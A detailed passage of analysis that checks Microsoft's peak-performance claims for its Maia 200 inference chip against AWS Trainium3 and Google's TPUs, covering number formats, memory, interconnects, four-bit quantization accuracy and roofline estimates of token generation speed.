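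Two of the ratios depend on which AWS page is used. The specification page lists 671 TFLOPS for BF16, but the programming manual lists 79 per core, or about 632 for the chip, and the formula above gives 629 when each element handles one pair at a time. On the lower figures, Maia 200 is about 2.0 times as fast in BF16, the same ratio as in FP8. The manual also lists a memory bandwidth of 4.7 TB/s, compared with 4.9 on the specification page, which would raise the bandwidth ratio from 1.43 to 1.49. Microsoft used the higher figure in both cases, which favors Amazon.

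Shrout's table gives no SRAM capacity for Trainium3, but AWS's manual does. Each of the chip's eight cores has 32 mebibytes of general working memory and another two for collecting the results of matrix multiplications, for a total of 272 mebibytes. Maia 200 has 272 megabytes. A mebibyte is about 5% larger than a megabyte, so Trainium3 has slightly more if both companies use their units strictly. Maia 200 therefore has no advantage over Trainium3 in SRAM capacity, although Microsoft promotes its SRAM as one of the chip's strengths.

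### Is Trainium3 a training chip?

Trainium3's name fits heise's objection that it is mainly a training chip. But AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* describes the servers as "purpose-built for high-performance deep learning training and inference" and adds that the links between the chips particularly suit models that produce their output step by step.

Amazon also uses Trainium3 for inference. When it released the chip, Amazon reported that Bedrock, its service for renting access to AI models, was already running production workloads on it. Its showcase customer was Decart, which generates video in real time. Amazon said Decart was producing frames four times as fast as on GPUs at half the cost. Amazon gave no method for that comparison, but generating video for users is inference. Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck* noted at the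 time that AWS had originally launched Trainium for training and was now stressing how heavily customers used it for inference.

By autumn 2026 the objection looked almost backwards. According to Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, Anthropic runs production inference on both Trainium2 and Trainium3, and Trainium has historically been great for inference but a poorer fit for research training. Researchers keep changing their models' designs and need software that supports many different operations, which Amazon's did not. A company serving a finished model can tune the code for that one design. The first Trainium3 results on InferenceX, a public inference benchmark, have since appeared in *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026).

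The specifications don't support heise's explanation either. If Amazon had given up inference speed to make a better training chip, Trainium3 ought to do well in BF16, the usual training format, but it has roughly half of Maia 200's throughput there, as it does in FP8. Google's TPU v7 does beat Maia 200 in BF16.

A better objection to a chip-by-chip comparison is that it leaves out cost. Patel and colleagues describe Amazon as aiming for the most performance per dollar of total cost, with particular emphasis on lowering the cost. A company with that goal may accept a slower chip if it can build and run enough of them cheaply. Microsoft's ratio of four would then be accurate but a poor guide to which company produces tokens for less.

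### Whole systems

Amazon rents out Trainium3 in large systems called UltraServers, in which every chip can reach every other through switches. The bigger version has 144 chips, and AWS lists its totals as 362 petaFLOPS in FP8, 20.7 TB of HBM and 706 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The FP4 total is the same as the FP8 total. The smaller version has 64 chips, 161 petaFLOPS in FP8, 9 TB of HBM and 314 TB/s of bandwidth. Patel and colleagues expected most of the Trainium3 chips delivered in 2026 to go into an air-cooled 64-chip version that fills two racks, so the 144-chip totals describe Amazon's best system more than its usual one.

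Microsoft published no comparable totals for a rack of Maia 200s at launch, and a spokesperson did not respond when CRN asked for them. According to Guthrie's post, each tray holds four directly connected chips, and a cluster can have up to 6,144. One can still work out from the per-chip figures how many Maia 200s would equal the larger UltraServer.

| 144-chip UltraServer | Total | Maia 200 chips needed to match it |
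|---|---|---|
| FP4 throughput | 362 petaFLOPS | 36 |
| FP8 throughput | 362 petaFLOPS | 72 |
| HBM capacity | 20.7 TB | 96 |
| HBM bandwidth | 706 TB/s | 101 |

Nine trays of Maia 200 would match the UltraServer's FP4 peak, but matching its memory bandwidth would take 26.

A full cluster of 6,144 Maia 200s would have a peak FP4 performance of about 62 exaFLOPS (62,000 petaFLOPS), 172 times that of the UltraServer. That ratio mostly reflects how many chips each company counts as one system. Amazon also joins UltraServers over a slower network into clusters, which it says can have up to a million chips. Microsoft uses one communication protocol throughout its cluster, but only the four chips in each tray are directly linked, and traffic between trays passes through Ethernet switches.

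### Amazon's next chips

AWS does not appear to have responded publicly to Microsoft's comparison, and CRN's launch report includes no comment from AWS. However, later AWS announcements affect how long the comparison will stay relevant.

As of December 2026, Trainium3 is the newest generation of Trainium in general service. On 1 December, Amazon extended it with Trainium3SR, a system that pairs Trainium3 with a new chip built around SRAM. Trainium3 handles prefill and the new chip handles decode (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Amazon's Ergo model produces 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system. AWS offers Trainium3SR only as a limited preview so far.

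This division of labour makes Trainium3's lack of faster FP4 arithmetic more noticeable. Storing weights in four bits makes up for much of that lack during decode, but in the new system Trainium3 does the prefill, where arithmetic speed matters.

Amazon's original targets for Trainium4, from December 2025, were at least six times Trainium3's FP4 performance and three times its FP8 performance. Since Trainium3 runs both formats at the same rate, those targets imply a chip that is twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8, as Maia 200 already is. AWS chief executive Matt Garman has since raised the FP4 figure to ten times Trainium3's, with five times the memory bandwidth and twice the memory (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). That would be about 25,000 TFLOPS, or two and a half times Maia 200's FP4 rate.

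Customers can't use Trainium4 yet. Garman expects the first systems to enter production in the second half of 2027, by which time Microsoft also plans to be relying on newer Maia chips. Amazon will keep renting out Trainium3 in the meantime, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said it will also start selling the chip to outside buyers in 2027, according to Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*.

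## How large is the edge over Google's seventh-generation TPU?

Maia 200's peak FP8 performance is 5,072 TFLOPS, 10% higher than TPU v7's 4,614. CRN reported the advantage as 9%, perhaps because it divided the 458 TFLOPS gap by Maia 200's figure instead of the TPU's. Guthrie's claim of "FP8 performance above Google's seventh generation TPU" is true of peak specifications. But the lead is much smaller than Maia 200's fourfold lead over Trainium3 in FP4, and the TPU is ahead on two lines of Microsoft's table.

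| Specification | Maia 200 relative to TPU v7 | Chip ahead |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 throughput | 1.10 | Maia 200 |
| BF16 throughput | 0.55 | TPU v7 |
| FP4 throughput | no ratio | TPU v7 has no published figure |
| HBM capacity | 1.125 | Maia 200 |
| HBM bandwidth | 0.95 | TPU v7 |
| SRAM capacity | about 2.1 | Maia 200 |
| Scale-up bandwidth | 2.3 | Maia 200 |

Google's largest lead by far is in BF16, the format in which developers train most models. The TPU's BF16 throughput is 1.8 times that of Maia 200. The TPU also has a small advantage of 5% in memory bandwidth, which affects how fast a chip can generate answers. Maia 200 has 24 gigabytes more HBM, enough to hold another 24 billion weights in FP8.

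Maia 200 has 272 megabytes of SRAM, probably a little over twice the TPU's total. The TPU's total has to be inferred, because Microsoft's table omits it and Google's documents seem to disagree. *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)*, by Jajoo, Mehta and colleagues at Google, gives 64 megabytes per chip. But Google describes the 384 megabytes on a newer TPU as three times the previous generation's, which implies 128. The likely explanation is that TPU v7 consists of two pieces of silicon, which software treats as separate devices, and that each has 64 megabytes.

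### Why FP4 against Amazon and FP8 against Google

Google publishes peak throughput for TPU v7 in only two formats, BF16 and FP8. Maia 200 is slower in BF16, so FP8 was the only format in which Microsoft could claim higher throughput than a published Google figure. Amazon publishes Trainium figures for BF16, FP8 and FP4, and Maia 200 is faster in all three, by the largest ratio in FP4.

Microsoft didn't explain its choice of formats, though it had reasonable grounds to prefer the narrow ones because it designed the chip for inference. It could still have used FP8 for both rivals and claimed that Maia 200 has twice the peak performance of Trainium3 and 10% more than TPU v7. That claim would have been less impressive but easier to interpret.

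### Does TPU v7 calculate in FP4?

Google's documentation suggests that TPU v7 doesn't support FP4 natively. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood) performance optimizations* describes built-in acceleration for FP8 and doesn't mention FP4. According to Google Cloud, TPU v7 is the first TPU generation with native FP8 support in its matrix units. The clearest evidence is in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), which says that the next training chip, TPU 8t, "introduces native 4-bit floating point" and thereby doubles the throughput of its matrix units. Google probably wouldn't have presented this as new if TPU v7 could already do it.

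The TPU v7 has no FP4 peak, which undermines Shrout's claim, in a sponsored paper, that Maia 200 offers "more than 2x the peak performance of the TPU v7" in FP4. The ratio of 2.2 comes from dividing Maia 200's FP4 figure by the TPU's FP8 figure, so it is wrong as a comparison of FP4 specifications.

It is more defensible as an estimate of relative speed on a four-bit model, but only when arithmetic limits speed and the activations are also four-bit. If the activations need eight bits, Maia 200's peak advantage probably falls back to about 10%. Microsoft was more careful than Shrout, since Guthrie claimed an FP4 lead only over Amazon.

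### Is 10% larger than the uncertainty?

A modest drop in Maia 200's clock speed would remove its lead. Microsoft's January figure of 5,072 appears to assume 2.15 GHz. At the 2 GHz Microsoft used in its tests, the lead shrinks to 2%, and below about 1.96 GHz the TPU has the higher peak. Microsoft's best FP8 measurement, at about 90% of the January figure, was slightly lower than the TPU's calculated peak, though comparing a measured result with a calculated one isn't fair.

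Google's documents don't give enough detail to run the same check on the TPU. Jajoo and colleagues describe its matrix unit as a 256-by-256 grid, but Google's specification page gives neither the number of grids nor the clock rate. Sixteen grids at 1.1 GHz or eight at 2.2 GHz would produce the published BF16 peak of 2,307 TFLOPS. xpu.pub inferred 1.1 GHz from the chip's speed-up over an older TPU.

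Software can change the TPU's real speed by more than 10% without affecting its peak. Jajoo and colleagues tuned several training jobs on 64 TPUs. For a model with fewer than 20 billion weights, they moved the communication between chips onto the TPU's SparseCores, separate processors that can work while the matrix units calculate. This cut the time per training step by 22%, so the same chips completed 28% more steps per hour. A better attention routine cut step time by 12%. On a mixture-of-experts model with 110 billion weights, the SparseCore change cut it by 15%. These were training runs, so the percentages don't carry over directly to inference.

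On some models, Maia 200's real advantage in one step of attention could be much larger than 10%. Models split attention into parallel "heads", and Jajoo and colleagues report that heads 128 or 64 numbers wide leave at least half of the TPU's matrix unit idle in that step, because they don't fill a grid of 256. Maia 200 multiplies smaller blocks, 32 by 64, which fit evenly into a width of 128.

FP8 doubles the TPU's peak compared with BF16, but according to Google Cloud it speeds up training by only about 30% for suitable operations. A 10% difference in peak between two unrelated chips is therefore a poor basis for predicting which one is faster.

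### One-way and two-way link speeds

Maia 200 has 2.3 times the TPU's scale-up bandwidth, using either the makers' two-way figures or heise's one-way figures. Comparing one chip's two-way figure with the other's one-way figure gives a wrong ratio.

| Maia 200 figure | TPU v7 figure | Apparent ratio | Valid comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 TB/s, two-way | 1.2 TB/s, two-way | 2.3 | yes |
| 1.4 TB/s, one-way | 0.6 TB/s, one-way | 2.3 | yes |
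| 1.4 TB/s, one-way | 1.2 TB/s, two-way | 1.2 | no |
| 2.8 TB/s, two-way | 0.6 TB/s, one-way | 4.7 | no |

The mistake in the third row is easy to make because Shrout's paper gives both the one-way and two-way figures for Maia 200 but only the two-way figure for the TPU. Google has also quoted the TPU's speed as 9.6 Tb/s (terabits per second), in a statement reproduced in insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025). That equals the familiar 1.2 TB/s (terabytes per second). Misreading the terabits as terabytes would make the TPU's links seem more than three times as fast as Maia 200's.

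Microsoft's figure matches the hardware. Heise mentions 28 Ethernet ports at 400 gigabits per second each, which together carry 11,200 gigabits, or 1.4 terabytes, per second in each direction.

Google's figure is harder to reconstruct. Google Cloud lists 1,200 gigabytes per second per chip and 200 per axis, and calls both "bidirectional", but the chip's three axes add up to only 600. The 200 is probably what a chip can send to its two neighbours along an axis, which would make 600 the one-way total, matching heise's 0.6 TB/s, and 1,200 the two-way total.

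### Clusters of 6,144 and 9,216 chips

Google connects up to 9,216 TPU v7 chips in one pod, 1.5 times Microsoft's maximum of 6,144 for a Maia 200 cluster. The larger number of chips more than offsets Maia 200's advantage per chip.

| Largest cluster | Maia 200 | TPU v7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6,144 | 9,216 |
| Peak FP8 (exaFLOPS) | 31.2 | 42.5 |
| Total HBM (petabytes) | 1.33 | 1.77 |

A company training one very large model can use all those chips on the same job. The totals matter less for inference. According to Shrout, Microsoft observed that many inference deployments fit within a single rack. It wanted larger clusters mainly to place many different jobs wherever there was room and leave fewer chips idle.

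The networks reflect these purposes. Each TPU links directly to its nearest neighbours along three axes, and each axis closes into a ring, forming a 3D torus. Google builds pods from 64-chip cubes connected by optical switches. Google (2025) explained in slides for the Hot Chips conference that it can combine cubes into a "slice" of any size or shape for each job, and that a failed node affects only a small part of the system.

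A torus works well when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, as they do when training many kinds of model, but less well for serving a mixture-of-experts model, where a token may have to travel to any chip in the group. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate the worst case for 1,024 chips arranged 8 by 8 by 16. Each axis is a ring, so a message never has to go more than halfway round it, and the longest route takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. Google's new inference chip, TPU 8i, replaces the torus with a network called Boardfly, which reduces the longest route to seven hops.

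Microsoft built Maia 200's network of four-chip trays and Ethernet switches for inference from the start. Google's decision to drop the torus in its inference chip supports Microsoft's view that serving models requires a different network from training them, but it isn't evidence of how fast Microsoft's network is.

### Performance per watt

Maia 200 probably has higher peak FP8 performance per watt, but the size of its lead depends on uncertain power figures, including the 1,000-watt estimate for the TPU in heise's table.

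| Power assumed for Maia 200 | FP8 per watt relative to TPU v7 | BF16 per watt relative to TPU v7 |
|---|---|---|
| 750 W (Microsoft's TDP) | 1.47 | 0.73 |
| 880 W (estimate in heise's table) | 1.25 | 0.62 |

The 750-watt figure is better for Maia 200 alone, but the 880-watt figure may be better for this comparison because it comes from the same row as the TPU's 1,000 watts. Whoever prepared that row may have counted the same components for both chips. Comparing 750 watts with 1,000 might set a processor alone against a processor plus its memory.

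Maia 200's FP8 lead in performance per watt would disappear if the TPU drew less than about 680 watts, assuming Maia 200 draws 750 watts, or less than about 800 watts, assuming Maia 200 draws 880. xpu.pub's independent estimate of about 1,000 watts for the TPU makes both cases unlikely. In BF16, the TPU leads in performance per watt whichever figure is used for Maia 200.

### Google's response and its eighth generation

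Google does not appear to have responded to Microsoft's comparison. The closest thing to a response is Google Cloud chief executive Thomas Kurian's remark on an October 2026 earnings call that "we are selling much more than just a chip". According to Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, Kurian was explaining to investors what customers get when they buy a TPU system, not replying to Microsoft.

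Microsoft chose the right TPU to compare against, because TPU v7 was Google's newest in January 2026. It was barely on the market then. Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes* date its general availability to 31 March 2026, although insideHPC's headline had announced it in November 2025.

On 22 April, less than three months after Microsoft launched Maia 200, Google announced two eighth-generation chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, presented them in *Our eighth generation TPUs*.

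| Peak specification, per chip | Maia 200 | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 throughput (petaFLOPS) | 10.1 | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| HBM capacity (GB) | 216 | 216 | 288 |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 7 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| SRAM capacity (MB) | 272 | 128 | 384 |
| Scale-up bandwidth, both directions (TB/s) | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

TPU 8i is the closer match for Maia 200, since both are inference chips. The two have nearly the same FP4 peak, but TPU 8i has a third more memory and 23% more memory bandwidth. Maia 200 leads only in link speed. TPU 8t has a 24% higher FP4 peak than Maia 200. Vahdat claims up to twice TPU v7's performance per watt for both new TPUs, which would more than offset Maia 200's estimated lead.

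Google's announcement needs the same care with number formats as Microsoft's. Vahdat says a 9,600-chip TPU 8t pod peaks at 121 exaFLOPS and has "nearly 3x the compute performance per pod" of the previous generation. The 121 exaFLOPS is the chip's FP4 peak multiplied by 9,600, while the 42.5 exaFLOPS for a TPU v7 pod is an FP8 figure. If TPU 8t runs FP8 at half its FP4 rate, as Gupta and Mugazambi's description implies, its FP8 performance per pod is only about 1.4 times that of TPU v7.

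In November, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more eighth-generation systems. TPU 8i Max puts two TPU 8i chips in one package, which would give it about 20.2 petaFLOPS in FP4, twice Maia 200's peak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. On 12 November, Tom's Hardware still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon". As of December 2026, the eighth generation is Google's newest, but TPU v7 appears to be the newest in general service.

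Guthrie based his broader claim that Maia 200 is the "most performant" in-house chip on its FP4 performance against Trainium3 and its FP8 performance against TPU v7. Dighe and Levin named no number format when they called it "the highest performance chip of any custom cloud accelerator today". In January both statements were true for peak FP4 and FP8, but TPU v7 was well ahead in BF16. Since April neither has been true for FP4 if one counts chips that Google has announced. Maia 200 still has higher peak FP4 and FP8 performance than the TPUs in general service. Its FP8 lead over TPU v7, which does not support FP4, is 10%.

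## Can language models run in four-bit arithmetic without losing accuracy?

Large models can lose as little as 1–2% of their accuracy on standard tests when converted to four-bit arithmetic with the best methods. Smaller models lose more, especially on long mathematical problems, and often need extra training to recover. This matters for Microsoft's claim because Maia 200 has a peak of 10,145 TFLOPS only when both numbers it multiplies are four-bit. If a model's answers get noticeably worse in four-bit format (FP4), its operator will run it in eight-bit format (FP8), where the chip's peak is half as high and its lead over Trainium3 shrinks from fourfold to twofold.

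### Rounding six weights by hand

The usual four-bit format is E2M1, which has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit. The exponent selects a range, and the fraction bit selects one of two values in it.

| Exponent bits | Fraction bit 0 | Fraction bit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | 4 | 6 |

The steps get coarser as the numbers get larger, and the table has no value between 4 and 6. Software divides each weight in a block by the block's shared scale factor, then rounds the result to the nearest value in the table. The chip multiplies the rounded value by the same factor to recover the weight.

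Here are six weights with two possible scale factors. (A real block has 16 or 32 weights.)

| Original weight | Divided by 0.0625 and rounded | Recovered | Divided by 0.05 and rounded | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4.8 → 4 | 0.250 | 6 → 6 | 0.30 |
| −0.24 | −3.84 → −4 | −0.250 | −4.8 → −4 | −0.20 |
| 0.16 | 2.56 → 3 | 0.188 | 3.2 → 3 | 0.15 |
| 0.09 | 1.44 → 1.5 | 0.094 | 1.8 → 2 | 0.10 |
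| −0.04 | −0.64 → −0.5 | −0.031 | −0.8 → −1 | −0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 → 0 | 0 | 0.2 → 0 | 0 |

The sizes of the errors add up to 0.11 with the first factor and 0.08 with the second, or about 13% and 10% of the weights' combined size. Some errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel when the chip adds up products. The six original weights sum to 0.28, and the rounded ones sum to 0.25 or 0.30, depending on the factor.

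One unusually large number can reduce the accuracy of a whole block. If the row also contained a weight of 3, the scale factor would have to rise to 0.5, and the three smallest weights would all round to zero. Activations are especially prone to such outliers. Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* that some are up to 100 times larger than average.

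### MXFP4 and NVFP4

The two main four-bit formats both use the E2M1 values but scale them differently. MXFP4 is an open standard from the Open Compute Project, an industry group, and NVFP4 is Nvidia's own format.

| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per block | 32 | 16 |
| Scale factor for each block | a power of two | an eight-bit number with a fraction part |
| Additional scale factor | none | one 32-bit factor for the whole matrix |
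| Average bits per number | 4.25 | 4.5 |

The first scale factor in the worked example, 0.0625, is a power of two (1/16), as MXFP4 requires. NVFP4 can use a scale factor very close to 0.05, the value that would map the largest weight exactly to 6. Its blocks are also smaller, so an outlier makes fewer other weights less accurate.

NVFP4 still has no value between 4 and 6. In the example, its worst error is on the weight that landed at 4.8. *Four Over Six* (2025), using simulations with Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model, traces most of the format's accuracy loss to rounding values around 5 and very little to rounding the scale factors.

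Egiazarian and his co-authors compared the formats on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of several sizes, mostly with both weights and activations in four bits. MXFP4 reduced accuracy by roughly 10% in relative terms. The researchers then applied a method that spreads outliers across their block before rounding and adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for earlier errors. This brought MXFP4 to within 1–2% of NVFP4, and the large models kept up to 98–99% of their 16-bit accuracy in either format. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reports that simpler changes cut the average gap between the formats from 10% to under 1%.

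### Which format does Maia 200 support?

Maia 200 supports MXFP4. Microsoft says in its August paper that programmers can give each group of 32 four-bit numbers a shared power-of-two scale factor, in line with the Open Compute Project's standard. The paper doesn't list NVFP4.

NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200 Inference Accelerator* reported that Microsoft had abandoned its "proprietary MX data formats". These are MX6 and MX9, Microsoft's earlier designs. MXFP4 is one of the industry standards that replaced them, so the report does not imply that the chip lacks it. The same note places BF16 arithmetic on the chip's vector processors, but Microsoft's paper gives a BF16 rate for the matrix units, so the paper is the better guide to the hardware.

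Maia 200 accepts a second four-bit layout, E1M2, which has one exponent bit and two fraction bits. Its values are evenly spaced. Nvidia's Blackwell matrix units support only E2M1.

A developer with an NVFP4 model would probably have to convert it to run on Maia 200. Converting to MXFP4 involves some further rounding, and converting to a wider format gives up the speed of FP4. Much of the published evidence on four-bit accuracy concerns NVFP4, so it may overstate how accurate four-bit models would be on Maia 200.

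### Storing four-bit numbers and multiplying them

Storing weights in four bits saves memory on any chip that can unpack them, including Trainium3, but it doesn't speed up the arithmetic. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) gives the example of Apple's M5 chip, where compressing only the weights brings no gain during prefill because arithmetic is the bottleneck.

To reach its peak FP4 throughput, the chip has to multiply four-bit activations by four-bit weights. A developer can round the weights once, in advance, and check the result carefully, but the activations change with every prompt, so the system has to round them while the model runs.

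Maia 200 keeps the sums in 16 or 32 bits even when both inputs are four-bit numbers, so the accuracy loss comes mainly from rounding the inputs.

Maia 200 also has an intermediate mode that, according to Dighe and Levin, multiplies FP8 activations by FP4 weights "to maximize throughput without compromising accuracy". Neither they nor Microsoft's paper gives a speed for this mode, but the dimensions in the paper suggest that it runs at the FP8 rate.

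In FP4, a matrix unit takes in two 32-by-64 blocks per cycle, each occupying 1,024 bytes. In FP8, it takes in two 32-by-32 blocks, which occupy the same number of bytes. If the activations have eight bits, only a 32-by-32 block of them fits through their input in one cycle. The unit's output is also 32 by 32, so it can perform 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 multiply-adds per cycle, the same as in FP8, even if the weights are narrower.

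Nvidia's chips also multiply mixed FP8 and FP4 inputs at the same speed as pure FP8, according to the company's programming guide, *Blackwell SM100 GEMMs*. The speed doubles only when both inputs have four bits.

The 10,145 TFLOPS figure therefore almost certainly doesn't apply to Maia 200's mixed mode, whose peak is probably 5,072, about twice Trainium3's.

### How much accuracy do models lose?

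Researchers usually test this by converting a trained model to four bits and comparing its scores with the original's on the same tests. The results below come from models converted without retraining. AIME is a difficult American mathematics competition, and GSM8K is a set of school-level math word problems.

| Model | What the researchers converted | Test | 16-bit score (%) | Four-bit score (%) |
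|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-14B | weights, to MXFP4 | AIME 2022–2025 | 56.8 | 50.4 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | weights and activations, to MXFP4 | AIME 2022–2025 | 56.8 | 44.0 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | weights, activations and KV cache, to NVFP4 | AIME 2022–2025 | 56.8 | 50.1 |
| R1-Llama-8B | weights, activations and KV cache, to NVFP4 | AIME 2022–2025 | 36.7 | 23.1 |
| R1-Llama-8B | weights, activations and KV cache, to NVFP4 | GSM8K | 88.5 | 86.5 |
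| Llama Nemotron Super, 49B | weights and activations, to NVFP4 | AIME 2025 | 46.0 | 32.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30B | most layers, to NVFP4 | AIME 2025 | 89.1 | 85.0 |

The first five rows come from *ReQAT* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), and the last two from *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues, 2026), a report by Nvidia researchers. The KV cache stores a model's intermediate results for earlier tokens.

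The second row is closest to the conditions behind Maia 200's peak figure, and its loss is almost 13 points. The weights and activations each account for half of that loss. NVFP4 lost less accuracy on the same model, even with the KV cache also compressed.

An easy test can understate the loss of accuracy. R1-Llama-8B lost only two points on GSM8K but more than 13 on AIME. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 3.8 points on GSM8K in NVFP4 but only 1.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With 200 questions per test, the 1.3-point loss is within sampling error.

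Large models generally do better. Xin and colleagues state that plain conversion to NVFP4 works well for very large models. But size doesn't fully explain the results, since Llama Nemotron Super has 49 billion weights and still lost almost 14 points on AIME.

### Long reasoning

Models that reason at length may write tens of thousands of tokens before answering. A small early mistake can make everything after it wrong, and *ReSET* (2026) warns that rounding errors can accumulate over such a long chain.

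Lee and colleagues found that FP4 does most of its harm on tokens the model is normally certain about, such as digits and mathematical operators. The correct token nearly always remained the most likely one, but the model gave more probability to the alternatives. Since it picks tokens partly at random, it wrote a wrong digit more often. When the researchers let the 16-bit version choose only these confident tokens, the FP4 model regained much of its lost accuracy. Letting the 16-bit version choose the uncertain tokens helped much less.

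They also sorted R1-Qwen-14B's answers by length. Among answers of up to 8,000 tokens, the share that were correct fell from 92.1% to 84.6% in NVFP4. Among those of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, it fell from 12.9% to 6.3%. The drop is about seven points in both groups, but it halves the share of correct answers in the second. This is only weak evidence that errors build up with length, because the longest answers also tend to be attempts at the hardest problems.

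### Training can repair much of the loss

Developers can continue training a model while simulating four-bit rounding, so that it learns to work with the coarser numbers. Xin and colleagues trained the four-bit version to reproduce the probabilities the original assigns to each token. Llama Nemotron Super recovered from 32.3% to 45.6% on AIME 2025, almost matching its original 46.0%, and Nemotron 3 Nano rose from 85.0% to 87.9%. These results may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best of ten saved versions of each model by its benchmark scores.

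With extra training, Lee and colleagues got R1-Qwen-14B to 65.9% on AIME with both weights and activations in MXFP4. The original model scored 56.8%, but a 16-bit version given the same extra training reached 64.8%, so four-bit arithmetic caused no measurable loss of accuracy in this model. The smaller R1-Llama-8B regained only part of its accuracy, reaching 41.9% in NVFP4 against 48.8% for the 16-bit version with the same amount of training.

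Developers can also use four-bit arithmetic from the start of training. NVIDIA reports pre-training in NVFP4 with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with FP8. However, Xin and colleagues point out that developers still evaluate models trained this way in BF16. NVIDIA's result therefore shows that FP4 can speed up training without making the model worse, but it doesn't establish that the finished model also runs well in FP4 during inference.

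According to Dighe and Levin, industry results "consistently show" that formats such as FP4 can maintain robust accuracy. They cited no studies, and Microsoft's August paper gives no accuracy scores for FP4 on Maia 200. The evidence supports the claim that these formats can maintain accuracy, particularly for very large models and those whose developers retrain them, but not that results show this consistently.

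### Which models run in FP4?

Several developers have released four-bit versions of open models. The best known is OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose native format is MXFP4, the one Maia 200 supports. But Lee and colleagues list OpenAI's setup as four-bit weights with 16-bit activations, which saves memory but doesn't use FP4 arithmetic. Nvidia offers NVFP4 versions of several Nemotron models, including Nemotron 3 Nano. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence lists FP8 and NVFP4 versions among the releases in *K2-Horizon* (2026). These releases don't show how many companies serve the models in four bits.

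The best-known model on Maia 200 is GPT-5.2. In its launch post, Microsoft mentioned the chip's FP8 and FP4 hardware but didn't say which format the model uses. The only full-model test in the August paper used Qwen 2.5 7B with about two bytes per weight, which means 16-bit numbers. Microsoft has therefore not publicly confirmed running any particular model in FP4, the format behind the largest of its three performance claims.

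## How much of a peak advantage turns into faster token generation?

A higher arithmetic peak does not speed up token generation when a chip is writing an answer for a single user. Maia 200 would generate tokens about 1.4 times as fast as Trainium3 in that case, because its memory is about 1.4 times as fast, and its fourfold lead in FP4 arithmetic would make no difference. Arithmetic speed starts to matter when the chip processes many tokens at once, either to read a long prompt or to serve hundreds of users in the same step.

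### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

To process a token, a chip must use nearly every weight in the model. During prefill, it can fetch each weight once and use it for the whole prompt. During decode, it can't start on the next token until it has generated the current one, so for a single user it has to fetch the weights again for each token.

The 200-billion-weight model takes up 100 gigabytes at four bits per weight, and Maia 200 needs 14 milliseconds to read it from memory. The arithmetic for a 2,000-token prompt takes 79 milliseconds at peak speed, so memory speed doesn't limit it. The arithmetic for one token of the answer takes 0.04 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle for the rest of the 14 milliseconds and the chip averages 28 TFLOPS, compared with its peak of 10,145.

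Operators reduce this waste by batching, which means serving many users in the same step. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares batching to filling many orders with one trip to a warehouse. The trip takes as long as before, but that time is shared among all the orders.

Engineers at Microsoft and Google agree that memory is important. Microsoft's Dighe and Levin wrote at the launch that inference speed often depends on data movement "rather than peak FLOPs". In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, a Google paper, Ma and Patterson (2026) warn that a giant chip with high FLOPS does not necessarily perform well in decode. Memory matters more for models that reason at length before answering, because they spend more of their time in decode, according to *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026).

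### The roofline model

Engineers estimate the speed of a step with a simple formula:

step time = the larger of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ peak throughput)

The formula takes the larger of the two times, not their sum, because a chip can fetch the next weights while it calculates with the current ones. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* points out that without this overlap, the step would take the sum, which is at most twice the larger time. The name "roofline" comes from the roof-shaped graph of speed against operations per byte. Speed rises in a straight line while memory is the limit, then levels off at the chip's peak.

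Each weight takes part in two operations per token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, derives the batch size at which the two times are equal:

critical batch size = bytes per weight × peak throughput ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

Below that batch size, extra users barely lengthen the step because the chip is waiting for memory anyway, but above it, each extra user makes the step longer. The effect depends on the number of tokens in the step, whether they come from one prompt or many users. Consistent with this, *SPAD* (2025) reports two exceptions to the usual pattern: prefill became more sensitive to memory bandwidth with prompts of only 64 tokens, and decode became more sensitive to arithmetic speed with large batches.

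### Four-bit weights on Maia 200 and Trainium3

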